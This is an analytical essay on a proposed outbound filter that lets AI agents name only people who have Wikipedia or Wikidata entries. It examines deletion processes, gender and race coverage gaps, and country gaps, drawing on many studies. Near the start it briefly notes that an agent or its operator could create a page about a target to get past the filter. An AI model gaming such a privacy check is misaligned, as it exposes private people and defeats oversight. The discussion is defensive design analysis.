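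In clear cases, Wikipedia allows speedy deletion. An administrator, a trusted editor with extra powers, can delete a page without discussion if it is vandalism, breaches copyright or makes no credible claim that its subject is significant. Pages that exist mainly to disparage someone also qualify. Such a page may last only minutes, but during that time its target has an entry. An agent or its operator could exploit this by creating a page about an intended target.

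Proposed deletion is for articles that an editor expects nobody to defend. The editor adds a notice, and an administrator deletes the article after seven days unless someone objects. A stricter version covers unsourced biographies of living people, and anyone who objects has to supply a source to stop the deletion.

Disputed cases go to a discussion page called Articles for deletion. One editor nominates the article and gives a reason, and anyone can argue for keeping it, deleting it, merging it into another article or redirecting its title. After about a week, an administrator usually closes the discussion by judging which outcome the arguments support under Wikipedia's rules. The number of people on each side is not supposed to decide the outcome. A discussion can end early when the result is obvious. XOR'easter and Bayer describe the nomination of an article on Katie Bouman, a computer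 scientist who worked on the first image of a black hole. The discussion ended after one hour and 17 minutes with a decision to keep the article.

If the participants in a deletion discussion can't agree, the article normally stays. Its survival then shows only that there was no consensus to remove it. Huq and Ciampaglia break down the outcomes of 80,480 discussions about biographies between 2001 and 2023. About half ended in deletion, 43% in keeping the article (including discussions without consensus), 5% in a redirect and 1% in a merger.

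An editor who thinks the administrator misread a deletion discussion can request a deletion review, where other editors decide whether to uphold or overturn the result. The review is meant to check the decision, not to reargue the case. New sources can also justify recreating the article.

The subjects of articles can ask for deletion, but they have no general right to it. An administrator may delete an article at the subject's request if the subject is a relatively unknown, non-public figure and the deletion discussion produces no rough consensus. This wording again implies that some people with articles are not public figures. The exception is also one of the few points at which Wikipedia considers whether a person chose a public role, a factor *Gertz* treated as important.

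### What a lookup finds during and after a dispute

A lookup returns the same result for a deleted article as for one that never existed, so the filter can't distinguish people whom editors judged to have too little coverage from people they never considered. After a deletion, the Wikidata item loses its sitelink but may be kept because of its other references, so a filter that accepts any item can still release the name. A filter that uses a downloaded copy of Wikipedia will also release it until the operator installs a newer copy. These releases matter most for people whose articles were deleted because they asked.

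Redirects are riskier because the title still exists but leads to a page about something else. A filter that checks only whether the title exists would class a crime victim as a public figure if the victim's name redirects to an article about the crime. If the filter follows the redirect and then applies a threshold, it will measure the wrong subject. For example, if editors redirected an article about a senator's wife to his, the filter would count his sitelinks to 30 language editions when it looked up her name, and she would easily pass.

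The second kind of error would fall mostly on women. Huq and Ciampaglia found that when a deletion discussion ended in a merger or redirect, about 20% of women's biographies went into a man's biography, while fewer than 2% of men's went into a woman's. This probably affected only a few hundred women over two decades, but editors also make many redirects without a deletion discussion. To avoid this error, the filter should check that the page it reaches is a biography of the person it looked up, and otherwise treat the person as having no article.

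Editors can also move an unfinished article to draft space, which search engines don't index. An ordinary title lookup then finds nothing, but a search that includes drafts will find the page. The filter should exclude drafts, since anyone can start one about anybody.

During a deletion discussion, the article stays online with a notice at the top. Its title and sitelinks don't change, so a basic lookup treats it like any other article. A program could read the notice, but if the filter blocked every name under discussion, a single editor could stop agents from naming a politician for a week by making a bad nomination. It would be better to treat the article as undecided and look for other evidence, such as a record that the person holds public office.

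A designer could also require an article to have existed for some months. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, deletion nominations cluster soon after an article appears. An age requirement would exclude many articles that other editors have barely examined, including pages created to get past the filter. But people who have only just become public figures would stay blocked for longer.

### Donna Strickland and Clarice Phelps

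Donna Strickland, a Canadian laser physicist, had no Wikipedia article when she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics on 2 October 2018. She was the first woman to win it in 55 years. Her two co-winners had had articles since 2005, according to Huq and Ciampaglia.

Editors had tried twice to create a Wikipedia page for Donna Strickland. The first page was created on 7 March 2014, and another editor flagged it for speedy deletion within six minutes. *Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) opens with this episode and presents it as a judgment that Strickland's work was not notable enough. However, *Gender bias and statistical fallacies, disinformation and mutual intelligibility* (Bayer, 2021) points out that the page's history gives copyright infringement as the reason. Editors would have had to remove copied text whoever it was about, so the deletion doesn't show whether they considered her notable.

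The second attempt is better evidence. In 2018, an editor submitted a draft about Strickland, and in May a reviewer declined it because its references did not show that she qualified. The reviewer was judging the draft's sources rather than Strickland herself. In 2013, she had been president of the Optical Society, a leading learned society in her field. Someone who knew the academic criteria could probably have made a good case for her, but nobody did until the prize.

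A test based on whether someone has a Wikipedia entry would have classed Strickland as private until her Nobel Prize was announced and as public soon afterwards, although her prize-winning research dated from 1985. Before the announcement, the test would have stopped an agent from crediting her by name for a technique that laboratories around the world used.

Whether a person has a Wikipedia article can change repeatedly, as it did for the nuclear scientist Clarice Phelps. Huq and Ciampaglia describe her as the first African American woman to help discover a new chemical element. Editors deleted her article in February 2019 and twice more in April, then kept it as a draft until they restored it in February 2020. A filter could have classed her as public or private depending on the date, even though the work she was known for had not changed. Huq and Ciampaglia found 28,244 other entries that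 editors had recreated after an earlier deletion.

### Gender and race in deletion disputes

Strickland and Phelps became symbols of a wider complaint that Wikipedia's editors are too quick to doubt women's notability. Tripodi, a sociologist, often heard this complaint at the 15 edit-a-thons she attended, where volunteers write articles about women. Editors told her that others nominated their new articles for deletion within hours, and she found that some nominations were made during the event.

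Tripodi tested the complaint by collecting 22,174 biographies that editors had nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020. Over this period, women's share of all biographies in English Wikipedia rose from 16.83% to 18.25%, but their share of the nominated biographies was consistently above 25%. It reached 41% in April 2017, which Tripodi gives as an example of an unusually high month. Her study is sometimes cited as if that figure covered all of 2017.

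Tripodi also found that editors kept about 25% of the women's biographies nominated for deletion but only 17% of the men's. She calls the kept articles "miscategorized", because someone wrongly doubted that their subjects met the notability rules. On this reading, editors nominate women's biographies on weaker grounds than men's, and other volunteers must spend time rescuing them.

Bayer, who reviews research for the Signpost, a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, objects to both steps. He compares the first to a famous error about graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973, the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, which looked like discrimination. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and a closer analysis found a small bias in women's favour. Similarly, articles about women might more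 often be of kinds that attract nominations for deletion, whoever the subject is. Many are new, for example, and beginners write some of them at edit-a-thons.

His second objection is that a higher rate of keeping women's biographies is ambiguous. Tripodi takes it as a sign of bias against women, but other researchers have looked for bias in a higher rate of deletion. If either result can count against the editors, the measure doesn't test much. Tripodi's own account also suggests another possible explanation. Women in Red, a group that writes women's biographies, has a bot that warns members when someone nominates one of their articles for deletion. If they then add sources, more women's articles will survive even if the nominators were equally careful with both sexes.

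One of Tripodi's examples of the damage also looks doubtful. She reports that women's share of biographies fell from 17.90% to 17.53% within a week in February 2018 because many new biographies had been deleted from Wikidata. With about 1.5 million biographies, that drop would mean losing about 6,700 women's biographies in a week. Huq and Ciampaglia count only 9,432 women's biographies deleted after discussions in more than 20 years. The drop more likely came from a change in how Wikidata's items were recorded or counted.

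The choice of comparison group also makes a large difference. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, women are the subjects of 25.5% of biographies nominated for deletion, compared with about 20% of all biographies and 24.9% of those of living people. Living people are the better comparison because editors nominate their biographies much faster than those of historical figures. *Special issue on gender gap and gender bias research* (Huq, Shaw and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result from a blogger who examined deleted articles and found that women were the subjects of 23% of them, close to their share of living people's biographies.

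This comparison is still too simple, because articles about women tend to be newer and have had less time to be nominated for deletion. Huq and Ciampaglia account for this with survival analysis, which follows each article from its creation. They applied it to nearly two million biographies, 84,366 of which editors had nominated by November 2023. Among articles not yet nominated, those about women were nominated at an estimated 26% higher rate than those about men, after adjusting for whether the subject was living, recently dead or historical and for how old Wikipedia was when the article appeared.

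Once nominated, women's biographies again did better than men's, with 45.9% of discussions ending in deletion compared with 52.4%. When editors deleted a woman's biography, they took longer to decide than they did for a man's, even after the researchers controlled for the size of the discussion. These findings fit Tripodi's account and answer Bayer's point about new articles. They don't address his other concerns, because the model doesn't include the quality of an article's sources, its author's experience or its subject's occupation. The faster nominations are well established, but prejudice among editors is only one possible reason for them.

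Huq and Ciampaglia's figures on nomination outcomes also need careful reading. In their data, editors kept 43% of nominated biographies, compared with 19% in Tripodi's. Part of the difference may come from counting discussions without consensus as decisions to keep. Huq and Ciampaglia identified biographies by matching discussion titles to people in Wikidata. If someone's Wikidata item was deleted along with the article, the match would fail and the data would undercount deletions.

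The evidence on race is weaker. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi (2023), in *"Too Soon" to Count?*, studied 843 academics whose articles editors had nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020, and scored each person's presence in the news. White men whose articles were kept had significantly higher scores than white men whose articles were deleted. The difference was not statistically significant for white women, men of colour or women of colour. The researchers concluded that editors apply notability rules unequally by race and gender.

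XOR'easter and Bayer argue that news mentions are the wrong measure, because editors judge academics mainly by citations, professorships and honours. Their more damaging objection is that the study had 419 white men but only 69 women of colour, and a sample that small can easily miss a real difference. The gap between the typical scores of kept and deleted articles was wider for women of colour than for white men. Both critics are Wikipedia editors with an interest in defending the process, but the statistical objection doesn't depend on trusting them. The study doesn't establish whether editors treat academics of different races alike.

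For a filter, the number of articles deleted matters more than how quickly they are nominated, since an article stays online during the discussion. Huq and Ciampaglia's counts suggest that deletion discussions have hardly changed the balance between men and women. Women are the subjects of 19.79% of all biographies in their data, including deleted ones. The share would be 19.72% without the biographies deleted through discussions. This calculation leaves out speedy and proposed deletions and any biographies the researchers failed to match. It also cannot include articles that discouraged editors decided not to write.

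Julia Adams, Hannah Brückner and Cambria Naslund found a similar pattern when they checked nearly 3,000 American sociology professors at leading research universities against English Wikipedia, according to Huq, Shaw and colleagues' special issue. The women were less likely than men of similar seniority and citation record to have an article, but the researchers found no sign that editors deleted women's articles more often. Most of the women a filter misses have probably never had an article.

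## Gender gaps in who has an entry

About a fifth of the biographies in English Wikipedia are about women. In March 2026, WikiProject Women in Red, the volunteer group that writes women's biographies, counted 430,722 women among 2,119,863 people with articles, or 20.32%. Its count on 20 June was 435,186 of 2,135,812, or 20.38%.

Women's share is higher in Wikidata. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) found that women are 28.71% of the people whose items state a gender. About a fifth of the items about people don't state one, so women's share of all people in Wikidata could be from 23% to 43%.

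Measuring how many women a filter would miss requires another number besides these percentages, and that number is hard to find.

### Shares and coverage rates

The completeness premise depends on the coverage rate, the share of a defined group of people who have an entry. Women's share of all entries doesn't measure this, because it leaves out everyone who has no entry. Kronk found that 0.00% of the Catholic priests in Wikidata are women, but this isn't a coverage gap, because the Church doesn't ordain women. Women make up 81.40% of the nurses in Wikidata, but if they make up 90% of the nurses it could cover, a female nurse is only about half as likely as a male nurse to have an item.

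Suppose 1,000 people qualify for an article and 100 of them have one, 20 women and 80 men. If 200 of the 1,000 are women, then 10% of the women and 10% of the men have articles. If 500 are women, the rates are 4% for women and 16% for men. Women's share of the articles is 20% in both cases.

In general, if *s* is women's share of entries and *p* is their share of eligible people, women's coverage rate divided by men's is:

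*s* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

The table gives the result for three values of *p*. The middle column uses women's share of living people's biographies, which was 24.9% in 2023, because an agent's texts can do the most harm to living people. The calculation counts everyone who isn't a woman as a man, which hardly changes the results.

| Women's share of eligible people | English Wikipedia, all biographies (20.32% women) | English Wikipedia, living people (24.9% women) | Wikidata, stated gender (28.71% women) |
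|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| 35% | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

On the March count of all English biographies, women are slightly better covered than men if they make up 20% of eligible people. If they make up 35%, their coverage rate is 0.47 times men's, and if they make up half, it is about a quarter of men's. The June count would change only the 35% figure, to 0.48. Wikidata's ratios may be higher because women are more common among the researchers and relatives who meet its lower bar for inclusion, not because it covers female public figures better.

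Nobody knows what share of public figures are women, because there is no complete list of public figures. That is also why a designer would resort to an entry test. *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia* (Koren, 2025) tries to estimate the share for the most noteworthy people in history, using lists of essential subjects that Wikipedia's editors maintain. Women are 5.4% of the 203 people on one short list and 16.8% of the 14,645 people on the longest. Koren assumes that women's share keeps rising as a list gets longer, until it reaches half for all 117 billion humans who have ever lived. This gives about 25% for a list of as many people as English Wikipedia covers, which would put women's coverage rate at 0.77 times men's.

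Koren calls his extrapolation "rather pseudo-scientific". Editors chose the people on his lists, so if they tend to overlook women, his estimate of how many women to expect will be too low. The lists also go back to antiquity, when few women could hold office or publish, while an agent mostly writes about living people.

Any single value of *p* also hides large differences between occupations. The Women in Red page reproduces a 2023 analysis by Andrew Gray of living people with English Wikipedia articles. Among those born in the 1990s, 24.5% are women, but without athletes the figure is 50.5%. In that age group, 85% of the biographies are of athletes, four in five of whom are men. The overall share is therefore a poor guide to how a filter would treat a young writer or politician. Among people born in the 1950s, leaving out athletes raises women's share only from 21.1% to 24.7%.

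Gray's figures also show that about one in five living women with an article has no recorded year of birth, compared with one in eight men. A filter that uses age to tell apart people with the same name will therefore lack that information more often for women.

### American biology professors

Researchers can avoid guessing *p* by starting with a full list of people and looking up each one. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar did this in *Monitoring the gender gap in the coverage of biology professors on Wikipedia* (2026). They listed the 5,825 biology professors who had tenure or were eligible for it at 146 leading American research universities, and searched English Wikipedia for each by hand. They found articles about 197 of the 2,104 women (9.36%) and 278 of the 3,721 men (7.47%), as Dolan reports in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* (2026).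 The women were therefore 25% more likely than the men to have an article in 2024.

Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar used article creation dates to find that women were significantly less likely than men to have an article until 2018, and that the gap reversed in 2022. The timing is less certain than the 2024 result because the list contains only people still employed in 2024. Anyone who had an article in 2014 and has since retired is missing from the earlier years.

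The difference depends on rank. According to WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers*, there is no significant gap among assistant professors, very few of whom have articles. Among associate professors, 3.13% of women and 0.87% of men have one, but that is only about 18 women and 8 men. The evidence is much stronger for full professors, where 19.42% of women and 12.66% of men have articles, making women 53% more likely to have one. Across all ranks, women are only 25% more likely to have an article, because they hold 47% of the assistant professorships but 30% of the full ones, and few people get an article before becoming full professors.

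On average, the women with articles had published less than the men with articles and had fewer citations and a lower h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* of a researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each). When Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar sorted all the professors into 13 groups by h-index, women in the top nine groups were significantly more likely than men to have an article. They conclude that men now need a stronger research record than women to get an article.

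This conclusion depends on citations measuring men's and women's work equally well. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Publish Less and Are Cited Fewer Times* (2026) describes research, also led by Alvarez-Ponce, in which women received fewer citations than men who had published as many papers in similar journals, had equally long careers and worked at similar universities. If other scientists undervalue women's papers, a woman may have a better record than a man with the same h-index, and some of the women's apparent advantage would disappear. The comparison by rank doesn't use citations, so this objection doesn't affect it directly.

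Articles about women got as many views as articles about men with similar records and were available in about as many languages. A filter with a threshold based on page views or sitelinks would therefore probably not bring back the old gap among these professors.

Still, more than 90% of both the women and the men have no article. A filter that requires one would stop an agent from crediting most of these scientists by name for their discoveries. More women now pass the filter, but this is not purely good for them, because the filter will release details of their private lives as well as their findings.

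### Professors in other fields and in Germany

A second 2026 paper, *Who gets a Wikipedia biography?*, suggests that the finding for American biology isn't an outlier. Lina Spagert, Zeynep İnal and Elke Wolf surveyed 1,839 professors in Germany and checked whether they had articles in German Wikipedia. Bayer and Czarking0, in *Women in blue*, report that the women were more likely to have one, and the published coefficient implies odds about 40% higher than those of comparable men. The advantage was concentrated in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the researchers found no gender difference in other fields.

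The German study is weaker evidence than the American one. The professors chose whether to answer an online survey, and those who like publicity may have been more willing to reply. The researchers also looked at only one point in time, so they can't tell whether women there were once less likely to have articles.

They also found that neither the number of papers a professor had published nor awards made a detectable difference to the chance of having an article. Press coverage helped a little, while professors who were active on social media or had wide professional networks had noticeably better odds. Seeking an audience on social media is some sign of a public role, unlike knowing many colleagues, which may instead put a professor in touch with someone who writes for Wikipedia.

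Earlier studies mostly found that women were less likely than men to have an entry, as Adams, Brückner and Naslund did among American sociologists. In *The representation of female economists on Wikipedia*, Venus (2024) followed more than 32,000 economists, identified from publication records, between 2001 and 2019. Over the whole period, men had an English article 4.3% of the time and women about 2% of the time, so women were 53% less likely to have one. When Venus compared women with men who had similar publications, citations, prizes, editorships and seniority, the gap shrank to 9%.

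That remaining gap also closed over time. Women were behind men with similar records until 2016, roughly level in 2017 and 2018, and ahead in 2019. The economists' gap thus closed at about the same time as the biologists' gap, although the two studies define it differently. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar simply compared how many women and men had articles, whereas Venus found the reversal only after adjusting for the economists' records.

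Venus also found that neighbouring disciplines can differ widely. Female psychologists were 61% less likely than male psychologists to have an article, and still 31% less likely when their records were similar. In mathematics there was no significant difference before accounting for records, and women were 72% more likely to have an article than men with similar records. Women make up a smaller proportion of mathematicians than of psychologists, so volunteers looking for women to write about may get through the best-known women in mathematics sooner. Venus's data can't confirm this explanation, but the contrast is a good reason not to apply a result from one field to another.

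### What Women in Red changed

Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar attribute much of the reversal in biology to Women in Red. The group started in July 2015, after its founders learned that only 15.53% of English Wikipedia's biographies were about women. On Wikipedia, a link to an article that doesn't exist yet appears in red. The group keeps long lists of these links for women who seem notable, sorted by occupation and country, and its members write the missing articles.

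Editors have created 163 of the female biologists' articles since 2015. People affiliated with Women in Red wrote 78 of them, according to Bayer and Czarking0, and students wrote another 13 for university courses. Without the 78, only 5.7% of the women would have had an article, and they would have been about 24% less likely than the men to have one. That calculation probably overstates the group's direct effect, since other editors would have written about some of these women, but it leaves out anyone who started writing about women because of the group's publicity.

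Venus's results for economists are similar. By 2019, editors from groups and courses that aim to close the gender gap had written almost 100 of the roughly 250 articles about women in her sample. Without those editors' articles, women's share of the articles about economists would have been under 11% instead of 16%. In the 2000s, other editors had favoured men over women with similar records when choosing whom to write about, but from 2011 they favoured neither.

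Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* describes a study in which Langrock and González-Bailón compared articles from feminist edit-a-thons with 8,000 other biographies. The edit-a-thons produced new articles about women and increased the number of views. Women in Red's own tally of 255,624 new articles between July 2015 and the end of 2025 is much less informative, because a bot compiles the list from Wikidata and includes new biographies of women no matter who wrote them.

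This work has raised women's overall share of biographies slowly. In 2025, 28.33% of the biographies added to English Wikipedia were about women, but their share of all biographies rose only 0.26 percentage points because there were already two million articles. If editors kept adding biographies at the 2025 rate and in the same proportions, women's share would take about 47 years to reach 25% and could never pass 28.33%. Among American biologists, however, the gap went from significantly favouring men to favouring women between 2018 and 2022. A designer who tracked only the overall share would miss this change, or a gap opening in another profession.

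### Outside the universities

It is unclear how far these results extend beyond professors, and Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar warn that they may not hold even in other sciences. Academics are unusually easy for a campaign to cover because Wikipedia has separate notability criteria for them and universities publish staff lists and career details. A volunteer can quickly check whether a female biologist holds a named chair, but finding several independent profiles of a woman who runs a regional hospital takes longer, and such profiles may not exist.

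Volunteers also choose which professions to work on. Langrock and González-Bailón studied edit-a-thons about artists and scientists, and used athletes and politicians for comparison because no such campaign covered those professions. National politicians have little need for one because editors presume that they are notable, so women and men who hold the same office should both eventually have articles. Editors do not presume that local politicians are notable, and none of these studies measured whether women in local office are less likely than men to have an article, which would be more useful to a filter's designer than almost any finding about biologists.

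Broadcast guests are closer to the people an agent might write about. *Speaker Mining* (2026), a project that builds a database of guests on public broadcasts, found no Wikidata link for 37.7% of them. Many of them had presumably accepted a public role, at least on the subject they came to discuss. Some may have Wikidata items that the project failed to match, but an entry test would probably still block many people who have recently spoken to a large audience.

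The researchers state that Wikidata under-represents women, private citizens, and recent or regional public figures. They couldn't measure the gap for women among their own guests because their gender data came from Wikidata and was missing for guests without a link to it. Similarly, a designer who tested a filter for gender bias using only people with Wikidata items would leave out everyone the filter blocks for lack of an entry. The test would need a list from another source, such as a broadcaster's own records or an electoral register of candidates.

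*Traces Of Unequal Entry Requirement For Illustrious People On Wikipedia* provides some evidence on historical figures by analysing the links between biographies in several language editions. The women with articles had more significant connections to the rest of the network than the men. The researchers take this to mean that women had to be more prominent to get in, though they also found the gap was narrowing. The inference is reasonable, but editors create the links as well as the articles. If Women in Red's members add more links to the women they write about, those women will look more prominent than they were.

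### Editors, sources or society

People who accept that women have fewer entries still disagree about why. Chemistry World's *Female scientists' pages keep disappearing from Wikipedia* attributes the gap to a combination of social pressures, the make-up of Wikipedia's editors and the encyclopedia's bureaucracy. Men make up an estimated 80% to 84% of contributors, according to Dolan, and may prefer to write about other men. Editors can argue that they only summarise published sources, which pay more attention to men, and publishers that men still hold more of the positions that attract attention.

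The cause of the gender gap affects what a designer could do about it. If editors overlook women whom newspapers cover well, the filter could find those women by searching newspapers. If newspapers overlook them too, that search would also miss them. If fewer women than men are public figures because fewer hold public positions, women's share of entries could be low even if the filter doesn't misclassify women more often than men.

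Venus's study of economists provides the best evidence on how much each cause contributes. Most of the 53% gap disappears when she adjusts for research records and seniority, so editors' preferences can't explain all of it. The remaining 9% is consistent with bias among editors, and it arose because nobody wrote the articles, not because editors deleted them. But a research record isn't a neutral measure of achievement. If journals, prize committees and other researchers undervalue women's work, adjusting for publications, prizes and citations hides part of that bias. The 9% is therefore better read as an estimate of what Wikipedia's editors added than of all the bias behind the gap.

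The sources Wikipedia draws on also underrepresent women, at least in scholarly publishing. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* covers 190,350 biographical articles published in academic journals between 1945 and 2014. In the early years, over 90% of the articles whose subject's gender the researchers could identify were about men. Women's share rose until the 1970s and then stayed at around 20%. English Wikipedia's share is almost the same, as would be expected if its editors simply followed the sources, but the match could be a coincidence because so many of Wikipedia's biographies are about athletes, whom academic journals rarely cover.

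News coverage has changed more. ANU Fenner School's *New research shows men still outnumber women as experts in science news* (2026) reports that women were 45% of the people quoted in Australian science news from 2018 to 2022, up from 20% in earlier studies. This may not lead to nearly equal numbers of Wikipedia articles, because a quotation is usually only a passing mention. An expert quoted every month may still lack the one or two detailed profiles that an editor would need.

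Researchers have also compared Wikipedia with outside reference works to try to separate the choices of Wikipedia's editors from everyone else's. The Signpost (2021) reports that some studies found the expected bias against women and others did not. An older encyclopedia is an imperfect standard, because if its editors left out most of the women who deserved an article, Wikipedia could match its coverage and have the same gap.

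It may be impossible to separate the causes completely, because entries also affect the sources they rely on. Venus used the gradual release of a tool for translating articles into other languages to estimate that having an article brings an economist about two more news mentions a year, perhaps because journalists look for experts on Wikipedia. A woman without an article therefore gets less of the coverage that might have earned her one. An outbound filter could make this worse, since agents that write about economics would name the economists who already have articles and leave out the rest.

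## Gaps by country and language

Most of the evidence on gender gaps is about professors in the United States and Germany, two countries that Wikipedia covers well. An agent may also write about a member of Kenya's parliament or a district official in West Bengal. The entry test can miss such people because nobody has written an entry about them, or because an entry exists but the filter can't find it.

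In *Filling in the Blanks?*, Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues (2025) review 45 papers on what Wikidata leaves out. They sort the gaps by subject into gender and race, wealth and development, occupation, geography, and a bias towards recent people and events. They divide geography into citizenship, culture and language, but warn that these probably overlap and may share causes. An official in a poor country whose language few editors read could be missing for all of these reasons.

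The review also sorts gaps by form, which is more useful to a filter's designer. A missing item for a public figure causes a false block. An incomplete item can also cause one, because the filter can't match an unrecorded spelling or confirm an office that the item doesn't list. One study in the review found that Western artists typically had four times as many statements in their items as non-Western artists.

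### Kronk's audit of Wikidata

On 6 August 2026, Kronk downloaded Wikidata's records of 6,505,428 people. Only 2,489,203 (38.26%) had a statement of citizenship. About 53% of these statements were for countries in Western Europe or North America, which have 14% of the world's population. "Western Europe" seems to be used loosely, since the 14% fits all of Europe, including Russia, plus the United States and Canada. The United States had the largest share of the citizenship statements, at 9.54%, followed by Germany and Japan with about 6.5% each, France with just under 6% and Indonesia with about 4%. Norway had 3.39%, although it has less than 0.1% of the world's population.

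The 53% describes only people with a citizenship statement, and 62% of people in the audit have none. If each person with a statement counts once, Europeans and North Americans with a recorded citizenship make up about 20% of everyone in the audit. The true share could be anywhere from 20% to 82%, depending on the citizenship of the people without a statement. Even 20% is above their 14% share of the world population, so the audit does overrepresent Europeans and North Americans, but it can't show by how much.

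Missing statements matter because, according to Kronk's tests, they are not spread evenly. It is hard to say whether they make the 53% figure too high or too low. Editors may leave more blanks for people from countries they know little about, which would make it too high. But script-created items for journal authors also have hardly any details, and many of those authors presumably work in Europe or North America, which would make it too low.

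Wikidata records citizenship for almost everyone in some groups. *Linking Speakers of the German Parliament to Wikidata* (2026) reports a citizenship statement for 99.6% of 4,325 speakers. Researchers who select people by citizenship will therefore find nearly all of Germany's parliamentarians but miss many other people. In *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, Das, Soni and colleagues (2025) selected people from 21 countries and regions this way, so their data left out anyone without a citizenship statement. A designer who used citizenship to compare a filter's errors between countries would leave those people out too.

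The audit is a preprint by a single author, and some of its figures are inconsistent. Kronk reports that Western Europe and North America are overrepresented 5.50 times, but 53% divided by 14% is about 3.8. The abstract gives 18.2% as the share of items with a description in a language other than English, although German descriptions alone cover 44.5%. In the results, 18.2% is the share of items with a Hindi label, so Kronk may have copied the wrong number.

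The citizenship count is also implausibly high, at 5,178,210 statements for 2,489,203 people, or more than two each, even though some people have several citizenships and Wikidata also records former states such as the Soviet Union. A database query that asks for several properties at once can return a row for every combination of values, so someone with one citizenship and three occupations may appear three times. If Kronk counted such rows, people with detailed Wikidata items carry extra weight in the 53%.

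Every person in the audit has an English label, although Wikidata doesn't require one. The query may have skipped people without an English label. If so, the audit left out the people an English-language search can't find. That would also help explain why the total looks low, since people have usually made up roughly a tenth of Wikidata's items, and a tenth would now be more than ten million.

Even a perfect count would be hard to judge against world population, because the number of public offices doesn't grow in proportion to population. Norway's parliament has 169 members for fewer than six million people, while the lower house of India's parliament has 543 for more than 1.4 billion. If Wikidata covered every member of both, it would still have about 80 times as many Norwegian members as Indian ones per head of population.

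Biographies of people who died long ago should be compared with historical populations rather than today's. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) examined about 237,000 biographies of people born between 1100 and 1900 and found that 77.9% had lived in Europe or North America. These regions had 18.75% of the world's population in 1820, so the gap is still large. But these figures don't show how many people elsewhere had public roles that would merit a biography.

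Kronk found that only 2.48% of the birthplaces he could classify were rural, compared with 27.4% of the world's population. This finding has a similar weakness, because Kronk classified birthplaces mainly with modern maps. A village where someone was born in 1850 counts as urban if a city has since absorbed it.

### Race and ethnicity

Missing statements are an even bigger obstacle to measuring race. Kronk found an ethnic group recorded for only 78,065 people, or 1.20%. Of those, 22.4% were African American, although African Americans are well under 1% of the world's population. Editors are probably more likely to record ethnicity for members of a minority and leave it blank for a white American or a Norwegian, so the high share is not good evidence that Wikidata covers African Americans especially well. Kronk's analysis also suggests that the blanks depend on things the data doesn't include,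 so a statistical adjustment can't easily correct for them.

Ripoll and colleagues cite research in which white people were 37% of the people in Wikidata but 84% of the scientists and 71% of the engineers. Since so few items record an ethnic group, these figures must cover only a small part of Wikidata or rely on race inferred some other way. Even if they are accurate, they are shares of entries rather than coverage rates, so they can't show whether a Black engineer is less likely to have an item than a white engineer of similar standing.

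A sound study would start with people who had stated their own race, such as respondents to a survey of professors, and check whether each one has an entry. Lemieux and colleagues' study of deletion disputes can't substitute for this, because everyone in it already had an article. None of this work gives a designer a usable estimate of how much more often the entry test would block people of one race than another.

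### Coverage of officials

Officials are a better test of coverage than population, because their office makes them public in matters connected with it and a government usually knows who they are. But OpenSanctions' *As the CIA closes The World Factbook* (2026) reports that very few countries publish a consolidated list of officials, with Denmark and Brazil among the exceptions. OpenSanctions runs EveryPolitician, a public database that combines official sources with Wikidata and has nearly 700,000 office-holders from 261 countries and territories. Even a short list can be hard to maintain. OpenSanctions had to rebuild its program for collecting the names of the Cayman Islands' top judges three times in two years because of changes to a website, although the judges stayed the same.

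Existing lists of politicians give researchers the denominator for a coverage rate, but someone still has to check which of the people listed have entries. Nuffield Politics Research Centre's *WhoGov dataset* covers 58,670 cabinet members in 177 countries between 1966 and 2023, and EveryPolitician has an official source with 94,456 Spanish mayors and councillors.

Wikipedia is unlikely to cover a large share of local officials because there are so many of them. *A Dataset of the Representatives Elected in France During the Fifth Republic* (2025) contains 904,984 people, most of whom must have held only local office. That is more than two-fifths of the number of biographies on English Wikipedia, which span all countries and periods. Even in a country that Wikipedia covers well, a filter that requires an English article will block the names of most councillors.

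*Fewer than 1 in 12 Nigerian politicians have English Wikipedia biographies* (2025), from the small Nigerian news outlet Prime 9ja Online, comes closest to giving a coverage rate for one country's officials. It compares the number of articles with the number of political posts going back to 1923. The table shows some of its results.

| Office in Nigeria | Posts or members | English Wikipedia articles | Rate |
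|---|---|---|---|
| President | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| Federal minister | 583 | 203 | 34.8% |
| Deputy governor | 214 | 58 | 27.1% |
| House of Representatives, 1979–2019 | 3,574 | 423 | 11.8% |
| Senator, 1979–2019 | 907 | 61 | 6.7% |
| State assembly member | 10,330 | 264 | 2.6% |
| State commissioner | 8,064 | 81 | 1.0% |

The headline rate of 8.3% isn't reliable. The outlet mostly counted posts rather than people, so a senator who served three terms counts as three posts but has at most one article. It found 529 articles on governors for 214 posts, and it counted the same 423 articles on House members in two periods. Counting those 423 once and capping the articles on governors and vice presidents at the number of posts would reduce the overall rate to about 5%. The outlet probably also missed some articles, since it is hard to believe that any Nigerian president lacks one.

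These errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop from about a third of ministers to fewer than 3% of state assembly members. Editors presume that state legislators in a federal country like Nigeria are notable, so most of the missing assembly members would qualify for an article. A filter that requires an English article would let an agent name the president but not most of the legislators who passed a state's budget.

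Hollink, van Aggelen and van Ossenbruggen chose members of the European Parliament for *Using the Web of Data to Study Gender Differences* because countries are easier to compare when the office is the same. Ripoll and colleagues report that differences between descriptions of male and female members were mostly associated with the members' countries. A designer who compares only men and women could therefore mistake a gap between countries for a gender gap.

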